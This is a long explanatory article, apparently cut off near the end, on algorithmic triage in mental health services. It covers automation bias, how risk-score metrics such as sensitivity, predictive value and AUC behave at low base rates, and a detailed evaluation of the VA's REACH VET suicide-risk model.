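# Algorithmic triage in mental health care and the displacement of clinical judgment

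## Mental health triage and the ways people rely on automation

Triage means deciding how urgently a person needs care, and what kind, when not everyone can have it at once. In mental health services, a clinician has usually made that decision after a short interview. Algorithmic triage gives part of this work to software, which may estimate a patient's risk from the medical record, score a questionnaire or conduct the interview itself. The result helps determine who gets the next appointment, who gets more care than usual and who is sent to an app or a class.

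Some triage software, usually called clinical decision support, only gives a clinician a prediction, alert or recommendation about a patient. Other systems route patients without a clinician reviewing the case. Both kinds replace some clinical judgment, meaning a clinician's own assessment of a patient from interview, observation, history and context. Whether patients are worse off depends on how the software compares with that judgment and on what happens when the two disagree.

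### Why services ration care

Services ration mental health care because more people ask for it than their staff can see promptly. NHS Providers, which represents health service trusts in England, reported that 396,802 children and young people were still waiting for a first contact with community mental health services in the three months to January 2026. The NHS Alliance reported 417,996 for the three months to April, when the median wait so far was 328 days, up from 280 a year earlier. The situation for adults with serious mental illness was slightly better than the year before, but 189,509 were still waiting for a second contact.

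Other queues move much faster. People referred to NHS Talking Therapies, the English service for anxiety and depression, waited an average of 21.5 days for a first appointment in 2024/25, according to a minister's answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Mental Health Services* (2026). That figure is not directly comparable with the children's figure, because it is a mean for people who got an appointment, while the children's is a median for people who had not. Still, the gap suggests that which queue a patient joins can matter as much as their place in it, and triage often determines both.

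In the United States, the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for former service members, has trouble finding staff. Of its 139 reporting facilities, 58% reported difficulty hiring psychologists, according to Military Times' *VA facilities struggle to staff mental health, nursing, safety positions, watchdog finds* (2026). This evidence is weaker than it looks because the VA Office of Inspector General's *OIG Report of Veterans Health Administration's Responses on Severe Occupational Staffing Shortages* (2026) records local officials' perceptions at one point in time, which the inspectors did not verify. The department also objects that a post can be hard to fill without being vacant. Waiting times are stronger evidence. About 80% of the department's mental health referrals to private providers led to an appointment within 30 days, and the rest took 56 days on average,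 according to Military Times' *Majority of VA mental health visits are timely, but referrals lag* (2026).

A triage clinician works at the head of such a queue. At Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system and insurer, screening a patient used to take a licensed clinician 10 to 15 minutes, a social worker who did the job for years told NPR's *AI in the mental health care workforce is met with fear, pushback*. In that time, a clinician will typically ask what made the person call now, how long the trouble has lasted and what it has stopped them doing. The clinician also asks about thoughts of suicide, past self-harm, drink, drugs, medication and who is at home. Each answer affects the next question, and a long pause before a "no" may lead the clinician to ask again in other words. The clinician then chooses a level of care: emergency help the same day, an appointment within days, a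 routine place on a list, or something lighter such as a class. This is little information for such an important decision, and a clinician who is tired or has not read the record can get it wrong even without software.

### Three kinds of tool

Some tools use health records to compute a risk score, a model's estimate of how likely an event, such as a suicide attempt, is within a set period. Developers fit the model to data such as diagnoses, prescriptions and hospital stays from past patients whose outcomes they know, then apply it to current patients. The care provider sets a threshold score above which it flags a patient or offers a service. The patient answers no questions and may not know that the score exists.

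Triage questionnaires rely on what patients report about themselves. A common one, the PHQ-9, has nine questions about symptoms of depression over the past two weeks, and the last is about thoughts of death or self-harm. Each answer is scored from 0 to 3, for a total of 0 to 27. A service can use this simple arithmetic to decide what care a person gets. For example, a low total might lead to a self-help app, a high total to an appointment, and any positive answer to the last question to a phone call.

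AI intake assistants replace the fixed form with a chatbot that asks why the person is seeking help, follows up on the answers and passes the result to the service. Limbic, a British company, builds assistants for intake and patient support. Its founder told NPR that it is "deployed across 63%" of the National Health Service, but it is unclear whether the company's figure refers to trusts, services or patients. In the same NPR report, John Torous, a psychiatrist who directs digital psychiatry at a Boston hospital, saw little clinical use of AI so far. He attributed this partly to the tools, which "are not well tested", and partly to their high running costs.

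### How to read a score's performance

The numbers in this example are invented to show the arithmetic. Suppose a service has 10,000 patients, 50 of whom will attempt suicide in the next three months. The base rate, the share of all patients who will make an attempt in that period, is then 0.5%. Suppose also that a model flags 500 of the patients.

| | Will attempt suicide | Will not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
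| Flagged | 20 | 480 | 500 |
| Not flagged | 30 | 9,470 | 9,500 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

In this example, the model flags 20 of the 50 people who go on to have the event, and that share is its sensitivity (40%). Its positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who go on to have the event, which is 20 of 500, or 4%. Flagged people have eight times the average risk, but 96% of flags are false alarms.

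Most of those false alarms come from the low base rate. Positive predictive value equals

(sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate)),

where the false-alarm rate is the share of people without the event whom the model flags, about 4.8% in this case. Move the same model to a clinic where 5% of patients will make an attempt, keep its sensitivity and false-alarm rate as they are, and the positive predictive value rises from 4% to about 30%.

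The AUC (area under the curve) measures how well a model ranks people by risk. It is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who will have the event than to a randomly chosen person who will not. Guessing yields 0.5 and perfect ranking yields 1. Because the AUC covers all thresholds and does not depend on the base rate, a model can have a high AUC and still produce mostly false alarms at the threshold a service uses.

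Accuracy, the share of all cases that a model classifies correctly, is very misleading when events are rare. The model in the table classifies 94.9% of patients correctly, but a model that never flagged anyone would classify 99.5% correctly. Accuracy is still a popular measure in research. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies and found that accuracy was the main measure in 39 of the 73 diagnostic studies with quantifiable outcomes, against 12 for sensitivity and 7 for AUC. Van Zyl (2026), in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, cites accuracies between 83.33% and 99.79% for machine diagnosis of conditions from depression to schizophrenia. Figures like these mean little for suicide prediction without the base rate in the group tested.

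### Additive flags and gatekeeping

A service can use the same score in two very different ways. It can treat the score as an additive flag, using it only to offer care beyond what the patient would get anyway, such as an extra phone call. It can also use a score or questionnaire for gatekeeping, which means deciding who does not get a service or gets a lesser one.

Under an additive flag, the 30 people in the table whom the model missed keep their usual care but lose the chance of an extra call. Under gatekeeping, they may lose the appointment itself because of the model's error. False alarms under an additive flag mean that 480 people get a call they did not need, which takes up staff time and may upset some of the people called. In a gatekeeping system that gives appointments to people above the threshold, a false alarm uses up an appointment that somebody else needed.

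The line between flagging and gatekeeping is less firm than the definitions suggest. A flag adds care without taking it from other patients only if someone has spare time to act on it. If a clinic has a fixed number of appointments and gives flagged patients the earliest ones, everyone else waits longer, and for them the flag acts as a mild form of gatekeeping, whatever its designers intended. This is most likely in services that are short of psychologists.

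An additive flag can also do harm if a clinician takes its absence to mean that the patient is safe. The experience of pilots who began to share their work with machines helps explain why a clinician might do this.

### Automation bias and automation complacency

As autopilots and flight computers took over more of the flying, crews spent more time watching instruments, and aviation investigators began to use "complacency" for crews who had stopped watching closely enough. Psychologists studying cockpit decisions in the 1990s, including Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, later introduced the term "automation bias".

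Automation bias is the tendency to give automated advice more weight than it deserves. It leads to commission errors, in which a person follows wrong advice, and omission errors, in which a person misses something because the system did not flag it.

In a hypothetical commission error in mental health care, a woman's questionnaire total falls in the moderate range, so the software recommends an online class for depression. On the phone, she tells the clinician that she has barely slept for a week and that the neighbours are listening to her through the walls. The questionnaire has no question about such beliefs. The clinician books the class anyway. Under Van Zyl's definition, this would be a clear case because the clinician already has information that contradicts the advice.

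An omission error could occur during a man's routine medication review. His record is nearly empty and the model has not flagged him, so the clinician skips the usual question about suicidal thoughts. The man, who has had such thoughts for weeks and would have admitted it if asked, goes home.

Automation complacency is checking an automated system less often than its error rate warrants. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, a paper on a questionnaire that measures people's tendency towards it, lists the elements on which most definitions agree: a person monitors an automated system, does so less often than some proper rate, and performance suffers as a result. The proper rate is hard to determine, so one missed error does not prove complacency. A clinician who rechecks one result in twenty may be careless if the tool errs one time in ten, but sensible if it errs one time in ten thousand.

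Researchers disagree about how to distinguish automation bias from complacency. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, link wrong advice to automation bias and missing advice to complacency. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on both and attributed omission errors as well as commission errors to automation bias. They concluded that complacency and bias are different manifestations of overlapping phenomena, with attention central to both. Their view seems more useful for triage, because in the medication review above it is hard to tell whether the clinician trusted the model too much or stopped looking.

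Parasuraman and Manzey also found that complacency appears when several tasks compete for a person's attention, as they do when a clinician listens to a caller, types notes and searches a record while others wait. Both complacency and automation bias affected experts as well as beginners. Simple practice did not eliminate complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias. Their evidence comes from automated and decision support systems in general, so it gives a reason to look for these errors in mental health care but no estimate of how often they occur there.

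People can err by accepting automated advice they should reject (over-reliance) or by rejecting advice they should accept (under-reliance). *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* uses the older terms misuse and disuse, and names bias and complacency as the two related causes of misuse. When a clinician overrides a system by deciding against its output, the decision may be good judgment or under-reliance, and only the facts of the case can show which.

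Rare events could plausibly lead the same clinician to make both errors. In the invented service above, 96% of the flags are false alarms, and a clinician who follows them up may soon come to discount them. But 99.7% of the patients without a flag will make no attempt, so the absence of a flag will look almost perfectly reliable. According to research summarised in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, complacency is more likely with highly reliable systems. Clinicians would therefore probably ignore many flags but relax when a patient has none, and all 30 people whom the model missed are among the patients without a flag.

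### Three routes by which judgment drops out

A clinician defers to a score when they abandon their own assessment of a patient because the score contradicts it. Experimenters can measure this by giving clinicians deliberately wrong advice and counting how many change their minds. Deference is not always an error and does not always hurt the patient, since models sometimes predict better than clinicians do.

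When clinicians check less, there may be no disagreement with the software to observe. They still sign off the decision, but they ask fewer questions, read less of the record, or look closely only at flagged patients, so they never form the view that might have contradicted the score. The override rate is therefore a poor measure of safety, because a service in which clinicians almost never override the software may have an excellent model, staff who defer to it, or staff who have stopped checking.

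A triage system can also leave the clinician out of the decision. A questionnaire rule sends the patient to an app, or an intake assistant books the patient into a class, and no clinician sees the case until later, if at all. Teaching clinicians about automation bias cannot correct this, because it results from staffing and design choices rather than a lapse of attention. It can happen without AI, too. Kaiser Permanente's therapists, who struck in March 2026 partly over triage, say that unlicensed operators reading from a script now do much of the screening.

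Research covers these routes unevenly. Strong and colleagues included only arrangements in which people and AI both contribute to a task, so they left out systems that route patients without a clinician. Of their 140 studies, 20 concerned screening and triage, and 17 of those reported favourable results. Many of these measured speed and the ordering of urgent cases in fields such as stroke care, where a scan can soon show whether an alert was right. A mental health service that sends someone to the wrong queue may not find out for months, or at all if the person never comes back.

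## How a risk score decides who gets care

People make most of the decisions behind a risk score before any current patient has one, including which event to predict and what score should prompt action. The best documented example is REACH VET, a suicide prevention programme that the VA introduced across its health system in 2017. The VA claimed that no health system had previously used this kind of risk model to guide care, according to *Veteran Suicide* (2022), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

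### From the record to a ranked list

The first REACH VET model estimates how likely a patient is to die by suicide within 30 days. Suicide is the outcome the VA most wants to prevent, but developers have few cases to work with. *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration’s REACH VET* (Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk, 2025) reports an average of 179 suicides a month among 6.3 million patients in 2018. Hospitals' own reports include only about one in three suicides among veterans in VA care, according to *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention*, a set of slides by John McCarthy, a VA researcher who helped develop the model. The developers therefore relied on death certificates.

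Harris and colleagues suggest training a model on suicide attempts and deaths together, because attempts are far more common. But an attempt enters the data only if somebody documents it, so the model would partly predict whose attempts get documented.

The developers collected data from 2009 to 2011 on every VA patient who died by suicide in a given month and on 1% of those still alive at the end of that month. They started with 381 variables from fields in the electronic record, including diagnoses, prescriptions, hospital stays, previous attempts and demographic details. The model therefore cannot account for a divorce that a patient never mentioned, or for a clinician's impression that he seemed frightened if the clinician entered no code for it.

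A model with hundreds of variables can fit chance patterns that do not recur in new patients. To reduce that risk, the VA brought in Ronald Kessler, a Harvard researcher, who cut the list to 61 variables with penalised regression, a method that shrinks the weights of variables that add little, many of them to zero. Prediction improves as variables accumulate, then levels off and eventually gets worse, he explained in Government Executive's *Inside VA’s yearslong AI effort to uncover veterans at high risk* (2025). The smaller model predicted about as well as the original. It is a logistic regression, which has the general form

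risk = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₆₁x₆₁)).

Each x is a variable, such as a recent suicide attempt or the number of recent emergency visits, and each b is the weight that the fitting procedure assigned to that variable. Some variables combine two facts, such as being divorced and male. The formula turns the weighted sum into a probability. The VA fixed the weights in 2017, so Harris and colleagues could apply the same weights to patients' data from 2018.

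Once a month, the software calculates this probability for everyone who has had VA care in the past two years and ranks the patients at each facility. Veterans outside VA care get no score. Government Executive cites figures showing that 49.6% of the veterans who died by suicide in 2022 had received neither health care nor benefits from the VA.

### Where the threshold comes from

REACH VET flags the top 0.1% of patients at each facility, or about 6,300 people a month nationwide. At the seven facilities whose staff GAO interviewed, the June 2021 lists ranged from 16 to 46 names.

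A threshold of this kind fixes the number of people on the list, so the level of risk needed to get on it varies. If every patient's risk doubled, the list would stay the same length. Because each facility ranks its own patients, a veteran could be on the list at one facility but miss it with the same score at another where more patients are at high risk.

The VA's published case for the top 0.1% is that risk is concentrated in that group, whose members died by suicide at about 30 times the overall rate in the original research. That is a good reason to help them, but it does not explain why the cutoff should be 0.1% rather than 0.2%. *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment* (McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues, 2021) applied the model to records from 2014 and 2015, before the programme existed. Of the patients who would have made the list,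 0.25% died by suicide within six months, against 0.18% of those ranked between the top 0.1% and the top 0.3%. These rates are close enough that a clinician who met one patient from each group would probably want to help both.

Staff time is the more practical constraint. The VA's researchers also studied the top 5% of patients, but a monthly list of that size would contain more than 300,000 names. A service could instead call everyone with a risk of, say, 2% or more, but it would not know in advance how many calls that meant. Most services have a fixed number of people to make the calls, so it is easier to set the cutoff score by how many patients they can call.

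Suppose the invented service, with 10,000 outpatients of whom 50 will attempt suicide in the next 90 days, has enough staff to follow up 500 patients. It now has a slightly better model, which has a sensitivity of 44% when it flags 500 patients, so it flags 22 of the 50. The table also shows what might happen with the same model if the service had half or twice as many staff.

| Patients staff can follow up | Attempts among them | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | Attempts among the rest |
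|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 15 | 30% | 6.0% | 35 |
| 500 | 22 | 44% | 4.4% | 28 |
| 1,000 | 30 | 60% | 3.0% | 20 |

The patient ranked 700th is "high risk" only in the last row, although she and her score are the same in every row. A "not high risk" label in her notes therefore reflects the service's budget more than anything about her.

### What staff must do with the list

Each VA facility has a REACH VET coordinator, who opens the month's list on an internal dashboard. For each new name, the coordinator has a week to find a suitable clinician, notify them and record this in the patient's notes. The clinician, usually the patient's mental health provider if there is one, has another week to check the record for gaps in care, such as missed appointments that nobody followed up, and contact the veteran. The clinician must also use that week to explain that the model identified the veteran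 as being at increased statistical risk and discuss what extra care might help.

This flag is additive, so patients who are not on the list keep their ordinary care. The VA also screens its patients for suicidal thoughts at least once a year, whatever their score. The score determines which patients the clinician must consider, but the clinician decides what to offer them. On paper, at least, the programme requires more clinical judgment.

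At first, staff often did not do what the program required. In March 2017, clinicians re-evaluated care for 46% of the patients on the list and staff tried to contact 43%, according to McCarthy and colleagues. By December 2018, the figures were 88% and 86%. VA officials told GAO that both had reached 99% by June 2022. The dashboard takes these figures from coordinators' and clinicians' notes to track whether the tasks were completed. It doesn't measure how much thought went into them, and a clinician could meet the requirement with a quick look and a voicemail.

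Suicide prevention coordinators told Government Executive that large caseloads and small teams made it hard to keep trying to reach veterans who did not respond. Support also varied a lot between facilities. A list that is manageable nationally may still be too long for a particular team.

When a veteran is identified again, staff do not have to repeat the outreach, and the clinician decides whether another call is necessary. GAO counted 351,234 identifications between February 2017 and June 2021 but only 98,814 different veterans, so 72% of the identifications were repeats. More than 1,400 veterans appeared over 20 times. Not making the same call every month is sensible, but a clinician who sees a familiar name for the tenth time may also stop asking whether anything has changed.

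### Whether the list finds people clinicians had missed

VA clinicians put a warning on the electronic record of a patient they consider at high risk of suicide. GAO compared these warnings with the model's lists and found that 76% of the veterans on the lists had no warning before they appeared there. Of all the veterans on the lists, 6% received a warning afterwards and 70% had none at any time during the period GAO examined.

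The model and the clinicians picked different patients, which the VA takes as evidence that the model adds something. That may well be true, but the figures would look much the same if clinicians had reviewed thousands of patients and correctly decided that no warning was needed as they would if the model had found thousands whose danger clinicians had overlooked. Telling these apart requires knowing what happened to the patients on whom the model and the clinicians disagreed.

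Officials at all seven facilities told GAO that they already knew most of the veterans on their lists, because these people were already in care. The VA's unpublished evaluations also suggested that the model may mainly identify patients who already get the most intensive mental health care. This is unsurprising because the model relies on recent hospital stays, diagnoses and previous suicide attempts, all of which appear more often in the records of people who get a lot of care.

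REACH VET sometimes identifies patients whom mental health clinicians are not already seeing. An official at one facility said that the model had picked out patients with newly diagnosed cancer, who were often in hospital but had no contact with mental health services, and thought that the programme helped these patients most. VA officials told GAO that they were considering a version that would look for high-risk patients who were drifting away from treatment. That would probably make better use of clinicians' time than reminding them about patients they had recently seen.

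### Women and the 2025 version

In 2024, the Fuller Project, a news organisation that reports on women, investigated the variables in the first model. According to *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025), it found that the model gave extra weight to veterans who were "divorced and male" or "widowed and male" but to no comparable group of women. The model also left out military sexual trauma (sexual assault or harassment during service) and intimate partner violence, both of which are linked to suicide among women veterans. The suicide rate among women veterans rose by 24% between 2020 and 2021, nearly four times the increase among men.

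Being male does predict suicide, so a model that ranked more men highly could still be accurate. But most veterans who die by suicide are men, so a model fitted to all the deaths will mainly reflect the circumstances in which men die. It can then perform well overall while ranking women badly. Because the list has a fixed length, a variable that moves men up also pushes some women off it. In McCarthy and colleagues' data, women made up 7.0% of the patients on the list and 7.5% of those just below it. That small gap is consistent with the criticism but does not prove it. A proper test would compare the model's sensitivity for women and men.

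The VA began using a second version, REACH VET 2.0, in June 2025. It adds military sexual trauma and intimate partner violence as variables and, according to *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk*, drops race and ethnicity. The new variables can help only if the information is in the record, so the model scores women who have told nobody about military sexual trauma as if it never happened. One in three women veterans tells a VA provider that she has experienced such trauma, but anonymous surveys suggest the true share may be more than two in three.

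It is less clear how many variables the new version uses. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients*, a summary of the research paper on REACH VET 2.0, describes a model with 650 predictors, including facts about the area where a patient lives. The researchers developed it on data from more than 7 million veterans between 2016 and 2019, using ensemble methods, which combine the predictions of several models. The summary connects this work with national deployment but does not state that the deployed version uses all 650 predictors. McCarthy's slides give the date of the switch but not the number of variables. The number in use may differ from the number in development, as it did for the first model, which had 381 variables in development and 61 in use.

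The Oak Ridge summary also reports that the new model finds more cases and performs equitably across demographic groups, but it gives no figures for either claim. Nextgov's *VA’s latest AI inventory includes new suicide, EHR-focused use cases* (2026) reports that the VA is also looking beyond medical records and preparing a tool to analyse the sound and language of calls to the Veterans Crisis Line.

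### Whether the programme reduces attempts and deaths

A model can rank patients well without helping any of them, since the benefit depends on what staff do next. That benefit is also hard to measure. Patients join the list when things are going badly, often after a suicide attempt or a hospital stay, and many would improve over the next six months without any extra care. Simply comparing the months before and after they join would attribute all of that improvement to REACH VET.

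McCarthy and colleagues made three comparisons in a study of 173,313 people. They first measured how each patient's outcomes changed between the six months before and the six months after joining the programme's list. They then compared this with the change among patients ranked just below the threshold, whom the programme did not cover. Finally, they ran the model on records from 2014 and 2015 and calculated the same difference for patients who would have been on either side of the threshold. If this difference was larger after the programme began, the programme may be the reason.

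For suicide attempts, the changes in the share of patients with a documented attempt were as follows, in percentage points.

| | Top 0.1% | Just below (0.1% to 0.3%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With REACH VET (2017–2018) | −10 | −4 | −6 |
| Before REACH VET (2014–2015) | −7 | −3 | −4 |
| Remaining difference | | | −2 |

The share of patients with a documented attempt fell by 7 percentage points among the highest-ranked patients even when there was no programme. By this method, the programme might explain 2 points of the 10-point fall among patients on the REACH VET list. After the researchers adjusted for age and sex, the estimate rose to 5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 3 to 6. They describe this as a 5% reduction in the probability of a documented attempt, and others often repeat that wording. The figure is a difference between shares of patients, so it does not mean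 that there were 5% fewer attempts than there would otherwise have been.

The true effect could be larger, because the study counted everyone on the list, including the many veterans whom nobody contacted in the early months. Staff who pay closer attention to a patient may also record attempts that they would once have missed, which would hide part of the benefit. But adjusting for only two characteristics more than doubled the estimate, so its exact size is not very reliable. Even after the three comparisons, the groups' attempts were following slightly different trends before patients joined the list, though the researchers considered these differences close to zero. Patients were not randomly assigned to the programme, and several of the researchers worked for the department that runs it.

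The other results were mostly favourable but modest. Patients on the list completed about 0.3 more outpatient appointments each over six months and had fewer psychiatric admissions and emergency visits. Those without a recent safety plan (a written plan for coping with a suicidal crisis) were about 8 percentage points more likely to get one. Outpatient mental health visits did not clearly change in number.

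The study detected no effect on deaths by suicide. In the REACH VET group with available death records, 84 of 30,288 people (0.28%) died by suicide within six months, compared with 0.25% of the similar group before the programme. Chance could easily explain the difference. But the study was too small to rule out a 10% reduction in suicides. The researchers estimated that they would need at least 430,598 observations to detect a reduction of that size, and they had only about 150,000.

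McCarthy's slides mention a later analysis, by Dent and colleagues, with "negative findings regarding mortality outcomes". In medical research, that phrase usually means that a study found no benefit, although it can also mean that it found harm. Either way, there is still no good evidence that REACH VET saves lives. Charles Worthington, the VA's chief technology officer, made a better supported claim when he told Congress that the programme had identified over 130,000 veterans and was reducing suicide attempts. His testimony is printed in the House Committee on Veterans' Affairs' *Advancing VA Care Through Artificial Intelligence* (2025). But the claim seems to rest mainly on the 2021 evaluation, which covers the first version of the model.

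### Why "not flagged" does not mean "safe"

In the hypothetical outpatient service, 28 of the 9,500 patients below the threshold will attempt suicide, or about 1 in 340, compared with 1 in 200 among all patients. A clinician who learns that the model has not flagged a patient should therefore be only slightly less worried. If the patient has just said that he cannot see a reason to go on, that statement should count for far more than the missing flag.

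Suppose, again with an invented figure, that clinicians' ordinary questions identify 40% of the patients who will attempt suicide, whatever their risk score. Without a model, clinicians would find 20 of the 50. If they follow up the 22 the model flags and keep questioning everyone else, they will also find about 11 of the other 28, for a total of 33. If they instead assume that unflagged patients are safe and stop asking, they will find only the 22, two more than without the model. A slightly worse model, one that flagged fewer than 20, would leave them finding fewer than with no model at all.

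Harris and colleagues found that, on average, only 3.4 of the 179 veterans who died by suicide each month were on REACH VET's list for that month. The other 98.1% had not been flagged. Because the list is so short, a clinician learns almost nothing about a veteran's risk of death from knowing that the veteran isn't on it. The rate among unflagged patients was 2.80 per 100,000 a month, compared with 2.85 for all patients. Harris and colleagues call the unflagged group "lower risk" instead of "low risk" because some of its members are in great danger and narrowly missed the top 0.1%.

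The model does better on attempts and deaths combined. The list covered only one patient in a thousand but included 14.5% of the people who attempted or died by suicide in the following 30 days. That concentration of risk is useful, but the other 85.5% were not on the list. These figures come from a period when the programme was running, so staff may have prevented some events among the flagged patients, which would have made the model look worse than it was. Harris and colleagues think this effect was minimal, given the modest results of the 2021 evaluation.

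Kessler told Government Executive that the VA could reach three times as many of those who die by suicide, for the same money and effort, by using a different model only on recently hospitalised patients. The research is still under way, but the claim is plausible because suicide is easier to predict in a group where it is more common. The VA would still need other ways to find people at risk who had not recently been in hospital.

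Questionnaires have the same weakness as scores. In one set of VA data, 72% of suicides occurred among patients who had screened negative on the last question of the PHQ-9, the one about thoughts of death or self-harm, according to McCarthy's slides. A negative answer and a missing flag are both weak evidence of safety, and a clinician who sees both may feel more reassured than the evidence warrants.

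### How a model can rank well and still be wrong about most people it flags

The Mental Health Research Network, a group of research centres in large American health systems, produced some of the best-known suicide models. *Predicting suicide attempts and suicide deaths following outpatient visits using electronic health records* (Simon et al., 2018) reported AUCs of about 0.85 for attempts and 0.86 for deaths within 90 days of a visit to a mental health specialist. Visits with the top 5% of scores accounted for 43% of later attempts. But only 5.4% of the patients in that top 5% attempted suicide within 90 days, and 0.26% died by suicide.

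There is no contradiction here, because the AUC does not depend on how rare the event is. The invented service has 199 patients who will not attempt suicide for every one who will. Its model flags 44% of those who will and about 4.8% of those who will not, so a flag multiplies a patient's odds of an attempt by roughly nine:

(1 ÷ 199) × (0.44 ÷ 0.048) ≈ 0.046, or 22 to 478.

Even at nine times a very low risk, most flagged patients will not make an attempt. For half of them to make one, with the same sensitivity, the model would have to flag only about 0.2% of the people who will not make an attempt, which is 22 false alarms among 9,950 people, compared with 478 now.

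The same arithmetic applies to Simon and colleagues' model. Its positive predictive value was about 20 times lower for deaths than for attempts, despite a slightly higher AUC, because deaths are much rarer. *External Validation and Updating of a Statistical Civilian Based Suicide Risk Model* (2023) applied a model developed on civilians to active-duty members of the US Navy. The model had an AUC of 0.77, and staff would have had to screen 366 people in its top risk tiers to find one case. Retraining on military data raised the AUC to 0.92, but staff would still have had to screen 200 people to find one. When the researchers tested the model on data from a different period, the AUC fell to 0.75.

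Better models can therefore help, but the base rate limits how much. The REACH VET list has some 6,300 names, and about 180 veterans die by suicide each month. Harris and colleagues calculated that even if the list included every one of those veterans, only about 2.8% of the people on it would die by suicide that month. The actual figure was 0.054%, or about 1 in 1,850, which leaves plenty of room for improvement.

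Some of the gains from retraining have been small. *Retraining the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET suicide risk prediction model* describes an attempt to refit the model for patients recently involved with the courts or prisons, who have a much higher suicide rate than other VA patients. The positive predictive value for attempts and deaths combined rose by 0.7 percentage points, enough to add about five more of these patients to the programme each month. The model did not correctly predict more deaths.

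A September 2025 meta-analysis in *PLOS Medicine* found the same pattern across many machine-learning models for suicide and self-harm. The models had classed as low risk more than half of the people who later harmed themselves or died by suicide. Of the people they classed as high risk, 6% died by suicide. This is far above the 0.26% in Simon and colleagues' top group, probably because many of the pooled studies covered people at much higher risk or followed them for longer, and positive predictive value rises with the base rate. A clinic using one of these models on its ordinary outpatients should expect a much lower figure than 6%.

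Whether such results are good enough depends on how the service uses them. If a flag leads to a phone call, a service can reasonably make 20 or more calls to reach one person who would otherwise attempt suicide, as long as the calls do little harm and the staff have time. If the service refuses treatment to people with low scores, it may turn away more than half of those who go on to harm themselves or die. This is one reason why, under English clinical guidance, services should not use risk tools to decide who is offered care.

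## What the models miss, and whether clinicians notice it

A clinician can improve on a risk score only by having relevant information that the model lacks and giving it about the right weight. Clinicians often have such information, because patients tell them a great deal that never reaches the record. Weighing it correctly is harder, and much of the error seems to come from this step.

### What the record leaves out

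Health records lag behind events in patients' lives. If a man's wife left him last week, the latest entry in his record may be a repeat prescription from the spring. If he mentions the separation to a nurse, she will probably type it into a free-text note, which REACH VET does not use. Even a coded entry would not affect his score until the next monthly run.

Records also leave out care given by other organisations. A woman who has just moved after two psychiatric admissions elsewhere appears to have no history until somebody asks her. Kimbrel, Beckham and colleagues (2021), who designed a suicide risk checklist, point out in *Development and validation of the Durham Risk Score* that models built on health records cannot score first-time patients.

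Some facts have no place in the record. *Developing a Suicide Risk Prediction Algorithm Using Electronic Health Record Data* (Hummel, Lorenz-Artz and colleagues, 2026) follows a team at GGzE, a Dutch mental health institution that treats about 17,000 patients a year. The team used the records of 5,044 patients to build a model that predicts suicide attempts and deaths within a month among inpatients with severe mental illness. GGzE has not yet used the model in practice.

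The team's list of likely predictors, drawn partly from interviews with clinicians, included the patient's social network and the quality of the relationship with the therapist. The record had no field for either. For the social network, the team used the number of contacts on file and some of their relationships to the patient, such as spouse or neighbour. For the relationship with the therapist, it used the number of main practitioners the patient had during the hospital stay. The team knew these were poor substitutes. A man whose contacts are an ex-wife and an estranged brother would look well supported, and a patient who had the same therapist throughout but distrusted her would seem to have a good relationship with her.

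Clinicians thought the best source of predictors would be the institution's suicide questionnaire, which staff were supposed to complete at least once a year, but only 21.95% of cases had a recent one. Clinicians suspected that their colleagues often completed it only when they were already worried about a patient. If so, the answers come from an unusually high-risk group. Questionnaires were also missing more often for patients under 18, although they had a rate of suicide attempts and deaths comparable to older patients'.

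Even the outcome was uncertain. GGzE's two registers gave different totals because one included only severe incidents. Clinical experts thought the overall numbers were too low and suspected that staff left out milder cases, perhaps partly because it was unclear whether the patient had meant to die. The team searched the daily notes for missing cases, but the software had trouble with phrases such as "not feeling suicidal" and with templates that put a question about suicide in every patient's notes.

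The tone of the notes was more useful. Clinicians wrote more negatively about patients who attempted or died by suicide than about other patients, especially in the most recent entries. So some of what clinicians sense gets into the record, even if nobody codes it.

Patients may also play down their symptoms. Nurses at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee ask patients a few standard questions about suicidal thoughts and behaviour. Figures in *Integration of Face-to-Face Screening With Real-time Machine Learning* (Wilimitis, Turer and colleagues, 2022) imply that about 31% of the suicide attempts in the 30 days after a visit were by patients who had reported no suicidal thoughts or behaviour. Some of these patients may have answered honestly and become suicidal later.

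Unlike a form, a clinician can ask again after hearing a flat voice or a badly timed joke. But research cited by Nock, Millner and colleagues (2022) in *Prediction of Suicide Attempts Using Clinician Assessment, Patient Self-report* suggests that patients often disclose more sensitive information to a computer than to a clinician.

### Clinical and statistical prediction

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether a clinician's extra knowledge leads to better predictions. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl separated two jobs that clinicians usually do together, collecting information about a person and combining it into a prediction, and focused mainly on the second. In almost all the studies he found that compared clinicians with formulas on the same outcomes, the formulas did at least as well. Grove and colleagues reached much the same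 conclusion in a far larger meta-analysis in 2000. Many of the comparisons were close, but clinicians were clearly better in only a few.

The usual explanation for why formulas predict better than clinicians is that people are inconsistent. A formula gives two patients with the same facts the same score, but a clinician may judge them differently because she is tired or has just seen a sicker patient. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) cites a study of judges who gave juveniles longer sentences after Louisiana State University's football team lost unexpectedly. This inconsistency makes even a knowledgeable person's predictions less accurate.

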